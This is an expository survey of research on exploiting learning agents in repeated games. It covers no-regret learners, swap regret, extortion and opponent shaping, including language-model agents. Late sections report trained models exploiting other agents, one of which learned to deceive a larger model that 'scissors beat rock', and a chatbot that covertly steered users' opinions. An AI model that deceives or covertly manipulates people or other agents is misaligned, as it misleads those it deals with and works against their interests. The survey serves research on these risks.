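The delivery firm knew how the navigation app reacted to slow trips, and it accepted three of them to get an empty road afterwards. Game theorists study this kind of planning in repeated games between a learner and an optimizer, who knows the learner's update rule and plans around it. They have worked out how much an optimizer can gain and which learning algorithms limit the gain. The learners in their theorems choose from a fixed list of actions, so a neural network that a company retrains on user feedback fits the description only loosely.

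### The slower side leads

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds as well as it can. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that whether a company deploying a model or its users lead depends on who updates faster, even though the company looks like the leader because users adapt to whatever it releases.

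Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every couple of hours, and spammers rewrite their messages once a week. A message that beats today's filter helps them little, because the filter will soon change. The spammers do better with the message that gets the most clicks after the filter has reacted to it. This makes them the leader, the side whose choice the other reacts to. If the filter stayed in place for months, the spammers would look for whatever got past it, and the provider would be the leader.

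Ride-hailing drivers have acted as the leader in this way. The platforms' software raises fares when drivers become scarce, so groups of drivers logged off together, waited for the fare to rise and logged back on. By the same argument, a company that retrains its model every five hours, as Cursor does, is the follower in relation to anyone who plans over weeks.

Zrnic and colleagues proved that if one side updates much faster than the other, and both use reasonable learning methods, play settles at the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. A company that can choose its update speed can therefore choose whether to lead or follow, and it may prefer to follow.

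A one-feature case of their result for linear regression shows why. Suppose a company predicts an outcome by multiplying a measured feature by a weight θ. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the outcome equals the feature plus some noise, and people want high predictions. If everyone inflates their feature by m, the average prediction rises by mθ. The company's loss (half the mean squared error, leaving out the noise) is

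½(1 − θ)² + ½m²θ²

The company's best reply is θ = 1/(1 + m²), so it relies on the feature less when people inflate it more.

Suppose each person can add at most 2. If the company moves first, people will add the full 2 at any positive weight, so the company picks θ = 0.2. Its loss is 0.4, and predictions rise by 0.4. If people move first, they anticipate the company's response and add only 1, because the rise in predictions, m/(1 + m²), is largest at m = 1. The company then picks θ = 0.5, its loss falls to 0.25, and predictions rise by 0.5, so both sides are better off than when the company moves first. If people can add at most 1, it makes no difference who moves first.

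This works only if the people act together, as the drivers did. Once the weight is 0.5, each person acting alone would want to add 2.

### What an optimizer can always get

The Stackelberg value of a game, V, is the most a leader can earn per round by committing to a strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, when the follower plays its best reply. If the follower has several equally good replies, the definition assumes it picks the one the leader prefers. V is at least as high as the leader's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, the usual prediction for two equally strategic players.

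Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an optimizer can earn almost V per round against any no-regret learner, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Over T rounds, the optimizer gets at least

(V − ε)T − o(T)

where ε can be as small as the optimizer likes and o(T) is a term that becomes negligible compared with T.

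To achieve this, the optimizer plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a learner with low regret can choose one only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. The proof requires only that the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

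To reach V, the optimizer must know the learner's payoffs, but not its algorithm. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers an optimizer that has narrowed the payoffs down to two possibilities. For any method the optimizer uses, there is a no-regret learner that leaves it short of V by a fixed amount per round in one of the two cases.

Deng and colleagues also proved that V is the most an optimizer can get, apart from an o(T) term, if the learner has only two actions or if one player's gain is always the other's loss. In other games, the optimizer may get more, depending on the learner's algorithm.

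### How a good record becomes a weakness

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) defined a class of learners that rarely choose an action with a clearly worse record than another. A learner is γ-mean-based over T rounds if, whenever one action's total payoff trails another's by more than γT, it chooses the trailing action with probability at most γ. The total counts what the action would have earned in every round so far, including rounds when the learner chose another action. A learner is mean-based if γ shrinks towards zero as T grows.

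Many standard methods are mean-based, including common versions of EXP3 and multiplicative weights. Multiplicative weights chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(η × the action's total payoff so far), where η is the learning rate.

Deng and colleagues give a game in which an optimizer can exploit any such learner. The optimizer picks a row and the learner picks a column. In each cell, the optimizer's payoff comes first. (The original has a small positive number that depends on γ in place of 0.1.)

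| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's preferred outcome is Bottom and Right, where its payoff is 2. But if it commits to Bottom, the learner's best reply is Middle. To make Right a best reply, the optimizer has to play Top at least half the time, and then it loses 2 at least as often as it gains 2. Its best commitment therefore has an average payoff of V = 0.

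Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. For simplicity, let the learner always choose the action with the best record. The totals develop like this:

| Rounds played | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
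| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

While the optimizer plays Top, Left's total payoff for the learner rises to 50 above Right's, and Middle's falls far behind. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. The learner keeps choosing Left for 50 rounds, losing its earlier gains, and then chooses Right for the remaining 450. The optimizer gains 2 in each of those 450 rounds. Middle is the best reply from round 501 on, but the learner doesn't switch to it because Middle's total payoff takes the whole second half to recover from its losses in the first. The optimizer ends with 900, or 0.9 per round, though no fixed strategy could gain it anything against a learner that replied well.

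A real mean-based learner shifts more gradually. With multiplicative weights and η = 0.05, the same plan earns the optimizer about 590, because it takes some losses while the learner is still trying Middle and Right. Deng and colleagues proved that in longer games, with the 0.1 payoff replaced by a suitably smaller one, the optimizer's average payoff approaches 1 per round against every mean-based learner.

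A developer who monitored only the learner's regret would conclude that the learner was doing well, even while it was being exploited. In the simplified game, the learner gains 50 from Left in the first half, loses 50 when the optimizer switches, and gets nothing from Right. Its total is 0, and the best fixed action would also have earned 0, so its regret is 0. With multiplicative weights, its regret is about 8. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) confirms that the exploited learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds in this game.

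The exploited learner receives 0, the same as if the optimizer had used its best fixed strategy. But the learner could have earned 450 more by choosing Middle instead whenever it chose Right.

### Knowledge and patience

The optimizer in this game is more capable than the learner only in a narrow sense. It knows the payoffs and that the learner chooses based on past totals, and it accepts earning nothing for 550 rounds in order to profit later. It can fix its schedule in advance, without observing the learner's choices or knowing which mean-based algorithm the learner uses. The learner doesn't account for how its present choice will affect what the optimizer does later.

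The planning horizon matters as much as the knowledge. If the game had ended after round 500, the same plan would have earned nothing.

Deng and colleagues treat the optimizer's task as a control problem, as Zhang and colleagues did with data poisoning. The learner's state is its list of totals. Only the differences between the totals affect its choices, so with three actions the state can be drawn as a point on a plane. The plane has one region for each action the learner can choose, and each move by the optimizer pushes the point in some direction. The plan above pushes it deep into the Left region, across the border into the Right region, and then towards the Middle region, which it reaches just as the game ends.

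Exploiting a mean-based learner requires a player who plans ahead. When every player uses a mean-based algorithm, play converges to the actions that remain after repeatedly removing those that are always worse than some alternative. Durmann and Kleber cite an earlier theorem by Durmann and other colleagues for this result. In many models of price competition, play therefore ends at or near a Nash equilibrium.

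### Selling to a buyer who learns

Braverman and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in auctions. Suppose a buyer values an item at $1 and can either buy it or stay out each round. The seller gives the item away for 500 rounds, which puts buying $500 ahead of staying out. The seller then charges $2. Each purchase now loses the buyer $1, but buying stays ahead in total for nearly 500 more rounds, so the buyer keeps buying. By the end, the buyer has paid about $1,000 for about 1,000 items worth $1 each, so the seller has taken all of the benefit.

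A seller who knew the value could have done the same by charging $1 every time. The method becomes more useful when the value changes and only the buyer knows it. Suppose the item is worth $1 or $2 in each round, with equal probability. A fixed price of $1 sells every time, and a price just below $2 sells half the time, so either earns the seller about $1 per round. Braverman and colleagues proved that against a mean-based buyer, the seller can bring average revenue as close as the seller likes to $1.50, the item's average value.

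The seller offers several possible bids that start out free and later become expensive, and times these changes so that the buyer pays nearly the full value at each valuation. The same auction works for any distribution of the buyer's values, so the seller doesn't need to know the distribution. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers competing for the item.

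There is some evidence that real bidders resemble these learners. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertisers on the search engine Bing, whose bids were mostly consistent with no-regret learning. This finding doesn't establish that the bidders were mean-based, or that anyone exploited them.

The full result also requires an unusual auction, in which the buyer sometimes has a reason to bid more than the item is worth. Overbidding never helps in common formats, such as auctions where the buyer pays their own bid. If the buyer rules out overbidding from the start, the seller does best with a pay-your-bid auction whose minimum price falls over time. Depending on how the buyer's values vary, this auction can earn many times as much as the best fixed price, or only a small part of the full value.

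Buyers can also protect themselves by using a different learning algorithm. Braverman and colleagues constructed a no-regret algorithm that prevents the seller from earning more in the long run than the best fixed price would bring in. It resembles an earlier algorithm for keeping swap regret low.

### Why low swap regret protects a learner

In the worked game, the exploited learner's ordinary regret was 0, but its swap regret was 450, the amount it would have gained by replacing every play of Right with Middle.

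Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* how a learner with low swap regret escapes this exploitation. The learner keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it chose each action. When it starts choosing Right, the new record contains only rounds in which the optimizer plays Bottom, and in those rounds Middle earns 1 while Right earns 0. Middle's 500 bad rounds are in the record for Left, so they don't count against Middle in the new one. The learner soon moves to Middle, and the optimizer then loses 2 per round.

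Deng and colleagues proved that this works in every two-player game of this kind. If the rounds are grouped by the learner's action and swap regret is low, then in each group with a substantial share of the rounds, that action was close to the best reply to the optimizer's average mix of actions. V is the most that the optimizer can earn from any mix when the learner gives a best reply, so the optimizer averages at most about V in each of these groups, and therefore overall. The learner in the worked game does not have low swap regret, because the optimizer always played Bottom in the rounds where the learner chose Right, and Right is not the best reply to Bottom.

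A learner with only two actions is safe for the same reason. It can replace the first action with the second, the second with the first, or both. Ordinary regret covers each single replacement, since each amounts to playing one action throughout, and the gain from making both is the sum of the two. With three actions, the learner can replace one and leave the other two alone, and ordinary regret doesn't measure the gain from that.

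Low swap regret is also necessary to prevent this kind of exploitation. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved that if an algorithm can end up with swap regret R, there is some game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg value in total. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) states that a no-regret algorithm has low swap regret exactly when an optimizer can't gain by varying its strategy over time, whatever the optimizer's payoffs.

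The protection can take many rounds to take effect. According to Mansour and colleagues, standard methods keep ordinary regret over T rounds with N actions to roughly √(T log N), while a well-known method for swap regret keeps it to roughly √(TN log N). With 100 actions, the second bound is ten times larger, so guaranteeing the same average regret per round takes 100 times as many rounds.

Hartline adds an example in which a leader can exploit a learner even when the learner's average swap regret is small. The leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner chooses Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner earns 0.01 if it chooses Right while the leader plays Up, and nothing otherwise. A learner that always gave its best reply would choose Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But if the leader always played Up, a learner that always chose Left would lose only 0.01 per round, and the leader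 would earn 1. If average swap regret falls as 1/√T, it is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, which still allows the learner to choose Left every round. After a million rounds it is 0.001, and the leader could still be earning an average of 0.1 per round.

### Choosing an algorithm in advance

A learner may have to choose its algorithm without knowing what the other player wants, as a large company might when it publishes its rules and then faces many unknown users. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, describe this choice as offering the other player, the optimizer, a menu of long-run results it can bring about. The optimizer picks the one it likes best. Each result is expressed as how often each pair of actions occurs. In the worked game, one item on the menu is 50 per cent Top and Left, 5 per cent Bottom and Left, and 45 per cent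 Bottom and Right.

All algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu, even though they work in different ways. The menu of every no-regret algorithm includes everything on that shared menu, and the menus of easily exploited ones include more.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues then asked whether one algorithm can be better than another against every possible optimizer. In some games, another algorithm does at least as well as multiplicative weights in the long run whatever the optimizer wants, and clearly better in at least one case. No algorithm is better in this sense than one with low swap regret.

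Low swap regret still isn't always the best choice, because a longer menu can contain items that both players prefer. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite a study of contracts in which an employer and a learning worker can both earn more if the worker uses an algorithm that the employer can manipulate. A learner with a good idea of the optimizer's aims could add results that suit both players to the low-swap-regret menu. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) studies how to compute a good algorithm when the learner can assign probabilities to the optimizer's possible payoffs.

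Real buyers also have limited budgets, which the basic theory leaves out. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) presents an algorithm that never exceeds the learner's budget and needs no prior knowledge of the game. Over T rounds, an optimizer playing against it can beat a budgeted version of the Stackelberg value by a total that grows only as √T. The algorithm's computing time per round is polynomial in the number of rounds and the number of learner actions.

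### Private information

In many markets the learner has information that the optimizer lacks, such as how much an item is worth to the learner that day. Game theorists model these situations as Bayesian games and call the private information the learner's type. This secrecy can make the learner easier to exploit.

*Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) studies a mean-based learner and an optimizer bidding against each other in auctions where the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. If the learner's value is fixed and public, the optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run. If the value is private and changes from round to round, the optimizer can earn much more in some auctions.

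Mansour and colleagues found games in which an optimizer beats the Stackelberg value even when the learner tries to protect itself by running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each type. Each algorithm compares its actions only within its own type. The optimizer doesn't know the type, so each of its actions affects all the algorithms, and it can exploit correlations between their choices over time.

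Mansour and colleagues therefore measure regret by swapping complete plans, each with one action for every type. They call this measure polytope swap regret and proved that keeping it low limits the optimizer to the Stackelberg value. Rubinstein and Zhao proved that keeping it low is also necessary for this limit, as long as no type is extremely rare. However, the known method's computing time grows with the number of plans, which is 100,000 for 10 actions and 5 types. Mansour and colleagues suspect that no method can avoid this growth.

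### Several learners at once

An optimizer who faces two or more learners is no longer guaranteed the Stackelberg value. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example in which two learners each choose A or B and earn 1 if they match. The optimizer earns 1 if both choose B and 0 if both choose A, but has only one action and so can't influence them. The Stackelberg value is 1, because matching on B is an equilibrium for the learners. But if both start with A, neither would earn more by switching alone, so they may stay there forever and leave the optimizer with 0.

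In a variation on this game, even the worst Nash equilibrium for the optimizer gives it 0, but the learners fall into a three-round cycle that gives the optimizer an average of −1/3. The optimizer can still guarantee itself a lower value, which D'Andrea calculates by allowing the learners' actions to be correlated.

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers an online marketplace where each seller uses a pricing algorithm. The marketplace's owner can watch all the algorithms and change the rules to increase its own profit, and the sellers may not know exactly how the owner makes money. Even if every algorithm has low swap regret, that may not protect the sellers from being manipulated as a group.

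This is partly because separate learners can become correlated through their shared history. Two sellers might both charge high prices in even rounds and low prices in odd rounds without communicating. An owner who changes its behaviour over time may be able to produce such patterns where no fixed strategy would.

Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that prevent this if all the sellers use them. The owner then gains nothing in the long run by varying its strategy, and one version keeps each seller's swap regret low even if another seller stops cooperating. However, the algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is a hard problem, and Collina and colleagues proved that no approach to the general problem can avoid this difficulty. The sellers could get around it by sharing secret random numbers, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and regulators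 often restrict what they may share.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

An optimizer that knows a learner's update rule may still be unable to work out the best way to exploit the learner. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) studies an optimizer with complete knowledge of the game and of a learner that uses multiplicative weights. It proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal plan. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve, which few computer scientists believe.) In the worst games, any efficient method falls short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round, however long the game lasts.

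Their proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, into a game. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extended the result to a much wider range of mean-based learners, using the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two of them linked. In their game, the optimizer has to activate a point before it can collect a reward there, and some of the learner's actions limit the reward when linked points are both active. A nearly optimal plan would therefore reveal a solution to the network problem. Finding such a plan is no easier when the optimizer can randomise its moves.

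These theorems give a learner weak protection because they concern nearly optimal plans in specially constructed games. The plan in the worked game earned 0.9 per round and took no computation. Assos and colleagues also list several cases with efficient solutions, including many auctions and contracts, games with two actions per player, and learners with a small memory. An optimizer can also look for a profitable strategy by trial and error without calculating the best one.

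Planning is much easier in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the optimizer only has to choose its best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round. Its total payoff then falls short of the best possible by at most the bound on the learner's regret.

The optimizer also has less to gain from exploitation in these games. It can secure the value of the game, a fixed average payoff per round, against any opponent, and its average surplus above that value shrinks towards zero against a no-regret learner. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that an optimizer who knows the update rule can still collect nearly everything that the regret bound allows. Over T rounds, its total surplus is the larger of 1/η and ηT, up to constants that depend on the game, where η is the learning rate. Part of this surplus comes from the learner's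 delay in reacting. In rock-paper-scissors, an optimizer can play rock until the learner favours paper, and then switch to scissors. Ignoring the constants, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a surplus of 100 over 10,000 rounds, while a rate of 0.1 gives 1,000, so a learner that reacts faster can lose more.

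## Training another agent through one's own behaviour

Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent will learn. The optimizer that exploits a no-regret learner does this with a plan for one small game. Researchers have also trained neural networks, including language models, to shape other neural networks, and some of these agents managed it without knowing the other side's update rule. (The word "opponent" is conventional, and includes agents with whom both sides could gain.)

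Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet once both defect and get 1 each instead of 3. When the game repeats, each player can respond to what the other did earlier. The strategy tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

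### Extortion

In the repeated game, one player can tie the two scores together so that the other's best reply is to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the last round can enforce

s_X − 1 = χ (s_Y − 1)

whatever the other player does. Here s_X is the extortioner's average score per round, s_Y is the other player's, and 1 is the payoff when both defect. The extortion factor χ is 3 in their main example, so whenever the other player gains a point above 1, the extortioner gains three. One strategy that achieves this cooperates with the following probabilities:

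- 11/13 if both players cooperated in the last round
- 1/2 if only the extortioner cooperated
- 7/26 if only the other player cooperated
- 0 if both defected

Suppose the other player always cooperates. Only the first and third probabilities then matter, and the extortioner's long-run rate of cooperation c satisfies

c = (11/13) c + (7/26)(1 − c)

which gives c = 7/11. The other player gets 3 in those rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the others, an average of 3.73. The same calculation works for a player who cooperates at random at some other rate:

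| Other player cooperates (%) | Other player's score | Extortioner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75 | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A learner that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its own score moves down this table and ends at 1.91. The extortioner doesn't have to learn or even pay attention. Press and Dyson simulated a learner that made small changes to raise its score against an extortion factor of 5. In all ten versions it ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94, but they didn't prove that every learner of this kind would do so. The extortioner also can't usefully raise the factor without limit, because the learner's best score falls towards 1 as the factor rises, and at 1 the learner has no reason to cooperate.

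The learner could refuse to cooperate to try to get the extortioner to demand less. But this makes sense only if the learner assumes that the extortioner may change strategy. A learner that only adjusts its own strategy to raise its score doesn't account for that possibility, and against a fixed strategy, refusing only lowers the learner's score.

Extortion also requires a partner who gives in. If two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each player's score must be three times as far above 1 as the other's, which is possible only if both score 1. As with the spam filter and the spammers, the side that changes more slowly has the advantage.

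### People who refuse the bargain

People don't always give way to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what kind of opponent they had. Half faced an extortionate program and half a generous one. Both programs made full cooperation the student's most profitable reply, but the generous one let the student come out ahead.

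The extortionate programs beat their partners, but students cooperated with them in only 34 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent for the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated. Against the harsher extortioner, cooperating 10 per cent less often cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. The generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones.

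The students may have had too little time to work out the best reply. But the generous programs were equally complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating, so Hilbe and colleagues think a wish for fairness was part of the reason.

Later experiments found conditions in which extortion is profitable. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Power over the partner may also matter. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, extortionate players earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the others, in a version of the game where partners could be replaced. Without such an advantage, extortion by people has tended to do badly. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded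 with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones until the researchers added a €10 bonus for outscoring a partner.

An AI system can also try to change people's opinions over time, but the evidence so far suggests that this is hard to do covertly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that open persuasion by AI beat champion debaters and raised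 nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. But as Velez and colleagues point out, a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their covert chatbot also had few chances to persuade if the policy seldom came up. It did not learn from how each user's opinion changed, so a system that planned around those changes might do better.

### Following the other agent's next step

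Extortion is a fixed strategy that mathematicians derived analytically. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that lets a learner discover how to influence another learner. LOLA predicts the other agent's next update and differentiates through it.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that determine how the two agents behave, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total rewards they can expect. A naive learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. If agent 2 is naive, its next step is

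Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

where η is the step size and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. Agent 1's reward after that step will be approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁

LOLA changes θ₁ to increase this quantity instead of V₁ alone. With δ as agent 1's own step size, the update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

- δ∇₁V₁ is the step a naive learner would take.
- ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain or lose if agent 2's behaviour changed.
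- ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's behaviour would alter agent 2's next step.

The product of the last two pushes agent 1 towards behaviour that will teach agent 2 something useful to agent 1.

Suppose each agent controls one number: agent 1 pays a bonus x for each unit of work, and agent 2 does y units. Each unit is worth 3 to agent 1 and takes agent 2 effort worth 1, so V₁ = (3 − x)y and V₂ = (x − 1)y. Both x and y start at 1. The ordinary gradient for agent 1 is −1, because a lower bonus saves money if the amount of work stays the same. A naive agent 1 therefore cuts the bonus, and agent 2 then learns to work less. LOLA adds the shaping term, which multiplies the value to agent 1 of another unit of work, 2 after the bonus, by the η units that each unit of bonus adds to agent 2's next step. With η = 1, the shaping term is +2 and the total gradient is +1, so LOLA raises the bonus.

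Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with negative payoffs, where mutual cooperation gives −1 each and mutual defection gives −2 each. Two naive learners learned to defect and scored −1.99 each. A LOLA agent scored −1.28 against a naive learner, which scored −1.54. Two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and scored −1.04 each. In this game, even the naive learner that LOLA shaped did better than it would have against another naive learner.

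The exact method requires the other agent's parameters, which a rival is unlikely to share. LOLA can estimate them from behaviour, but less reliably. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins on a grid, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had the true parameters, compared with about 60 per cent when they used estimates.

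LOLA also looks only one update ahead and assumes that the other agent is naive. When two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong to assume this about the other. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) identifies a related problem in LOLA's formula, which leaves out the effect of a change in θ₁ on ∇₂V₁. Restoring that effect is one of the keys to making shaping stable.

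### Learning to shape without the other agent's gradients

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method for shaping another agent without knowing how it learns. M-FOS treats the whole learning process as a larger game. In each move, the shaper chooses a complete strategy, the two agents play an episode with their current strategies, and the other agent updates by its own rule. After 100 such moves, a standard training method adjusts the shaper to increase its total reward over all of them. A move that loses points now can therefore increase the total if it makes the other agent easier to exploit 50 updates later.

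With the same payoffs as LOLA, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The naive learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2, the payoff for mutual defection, by always defecting, and ordinary extortion can't push a partner below that. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between something like extortion and plain defection. The learner took only a limited step each time, so it was always adapting to a strategy that M-FOS had already dropped.

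To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with one that could see M-FOS's next strategy and compute the best reply to it. M-FOS could no longer exploit the delay, and it settled on a strategy close to the extortion that Press and Dyson had described, with a score of −0.71.

M-FOS beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but Lu and colleagues ran two training methods and reported the better one, and with the other method the two agents drew. When M-FOS agents trained against each other, with naive learners phased out as partners, they cooperated and scored −1.01 each.

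The shaper still had a good deal of access in these small games, since it saw the other agent's current strategy, though not its gradients or update rule. In the Coin Game it saw only the effects of the other agent's actions, and it still scored 44.3 while a standard learner lost 24.6. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses M-FOS as a case study and credits it with guiding a standard learner towards socially optimal cooperation, but these scores look more like exploitation. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.6 each, and their combined score was about twice that of M-FOS and the standard learner.

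Training also repeatedly restarted the other agent and ran thousands of games in parallel. An attacker facing a single deployed system would probably need to practise on a copy of it or on a similar open model.

### Language models as shapers and targets

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. Both the shaper and its opponent ran on this model and chose each move by writing a single token. The opponent updated its weights after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated after 100 rounds, by which time the opponent had updated five times. The shaper's prompt contained the last pair of moves and a count of how often each outcome had occurred.

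The researchers tried several games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, each player does best by driving straight while the other swerves, but both lose badly if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, hunting a stag pays most but works only if both players do it. The table gives average scores per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
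|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The opponent in the first row kept cooperating even though it earned almost nothing and would have earned at least 1 by defecting, possibly because a learner that has nearly stopped defecting rarely sees what defecting would earn. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that initially cooperated 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. An ordinary learner with a summary of past moves could not do the same, so extra information alone didn't explain the shaper's success.

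In the last two rows, shaping left both agents better off. Two ordinary learners in the stag hunt usually settled for the safe, low payoff, while a shaper led its opponent to the better outcome every time. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the opponent played for its usual payoffs and nearly tripled its score. The same technique can help or harm the other agent, depending on the game and on what the shaper's designers reward.

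These agents couldn't talk to each other. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) added conversation in a game called Trust-and-Split. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then propose how to split the coins. They do best over time if they are honest and give the coins to whoever values them more.

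Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in this game, in a game without messages and in the prisoner's dilemma. It also taught a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which the researchers ran with little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to take advantage of the larger one, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. The larger model's weights were frozen, so the smaller model had learned to fool it without changing it.

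Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that is cheap enough for language models. An agent's advantage at a given step is how much better its result was than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where the sum runs over earlier steps k, A₂ is the other agent's advantage, β sets the strength of the effect, and γ is slightly below 1 so that recent steps count more. If agent 1 has been doing well lately, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help agent 2. If agent 1 has been doing badly, training discourages them. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

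In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents averaged 2.96 with each other, but only 1.0 when the researchers removed the added term. The scores in Trust-and-Split show how well they resisted greedy partners:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
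| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against it, the new agent learned to cooperate. In the last row, however, Advantage Alignment somewhat exploited partners who never retaliated. Training was also unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed text. The method also requires the other agent's rewards during training, which a company is unlikely to have for a competitor's agent.

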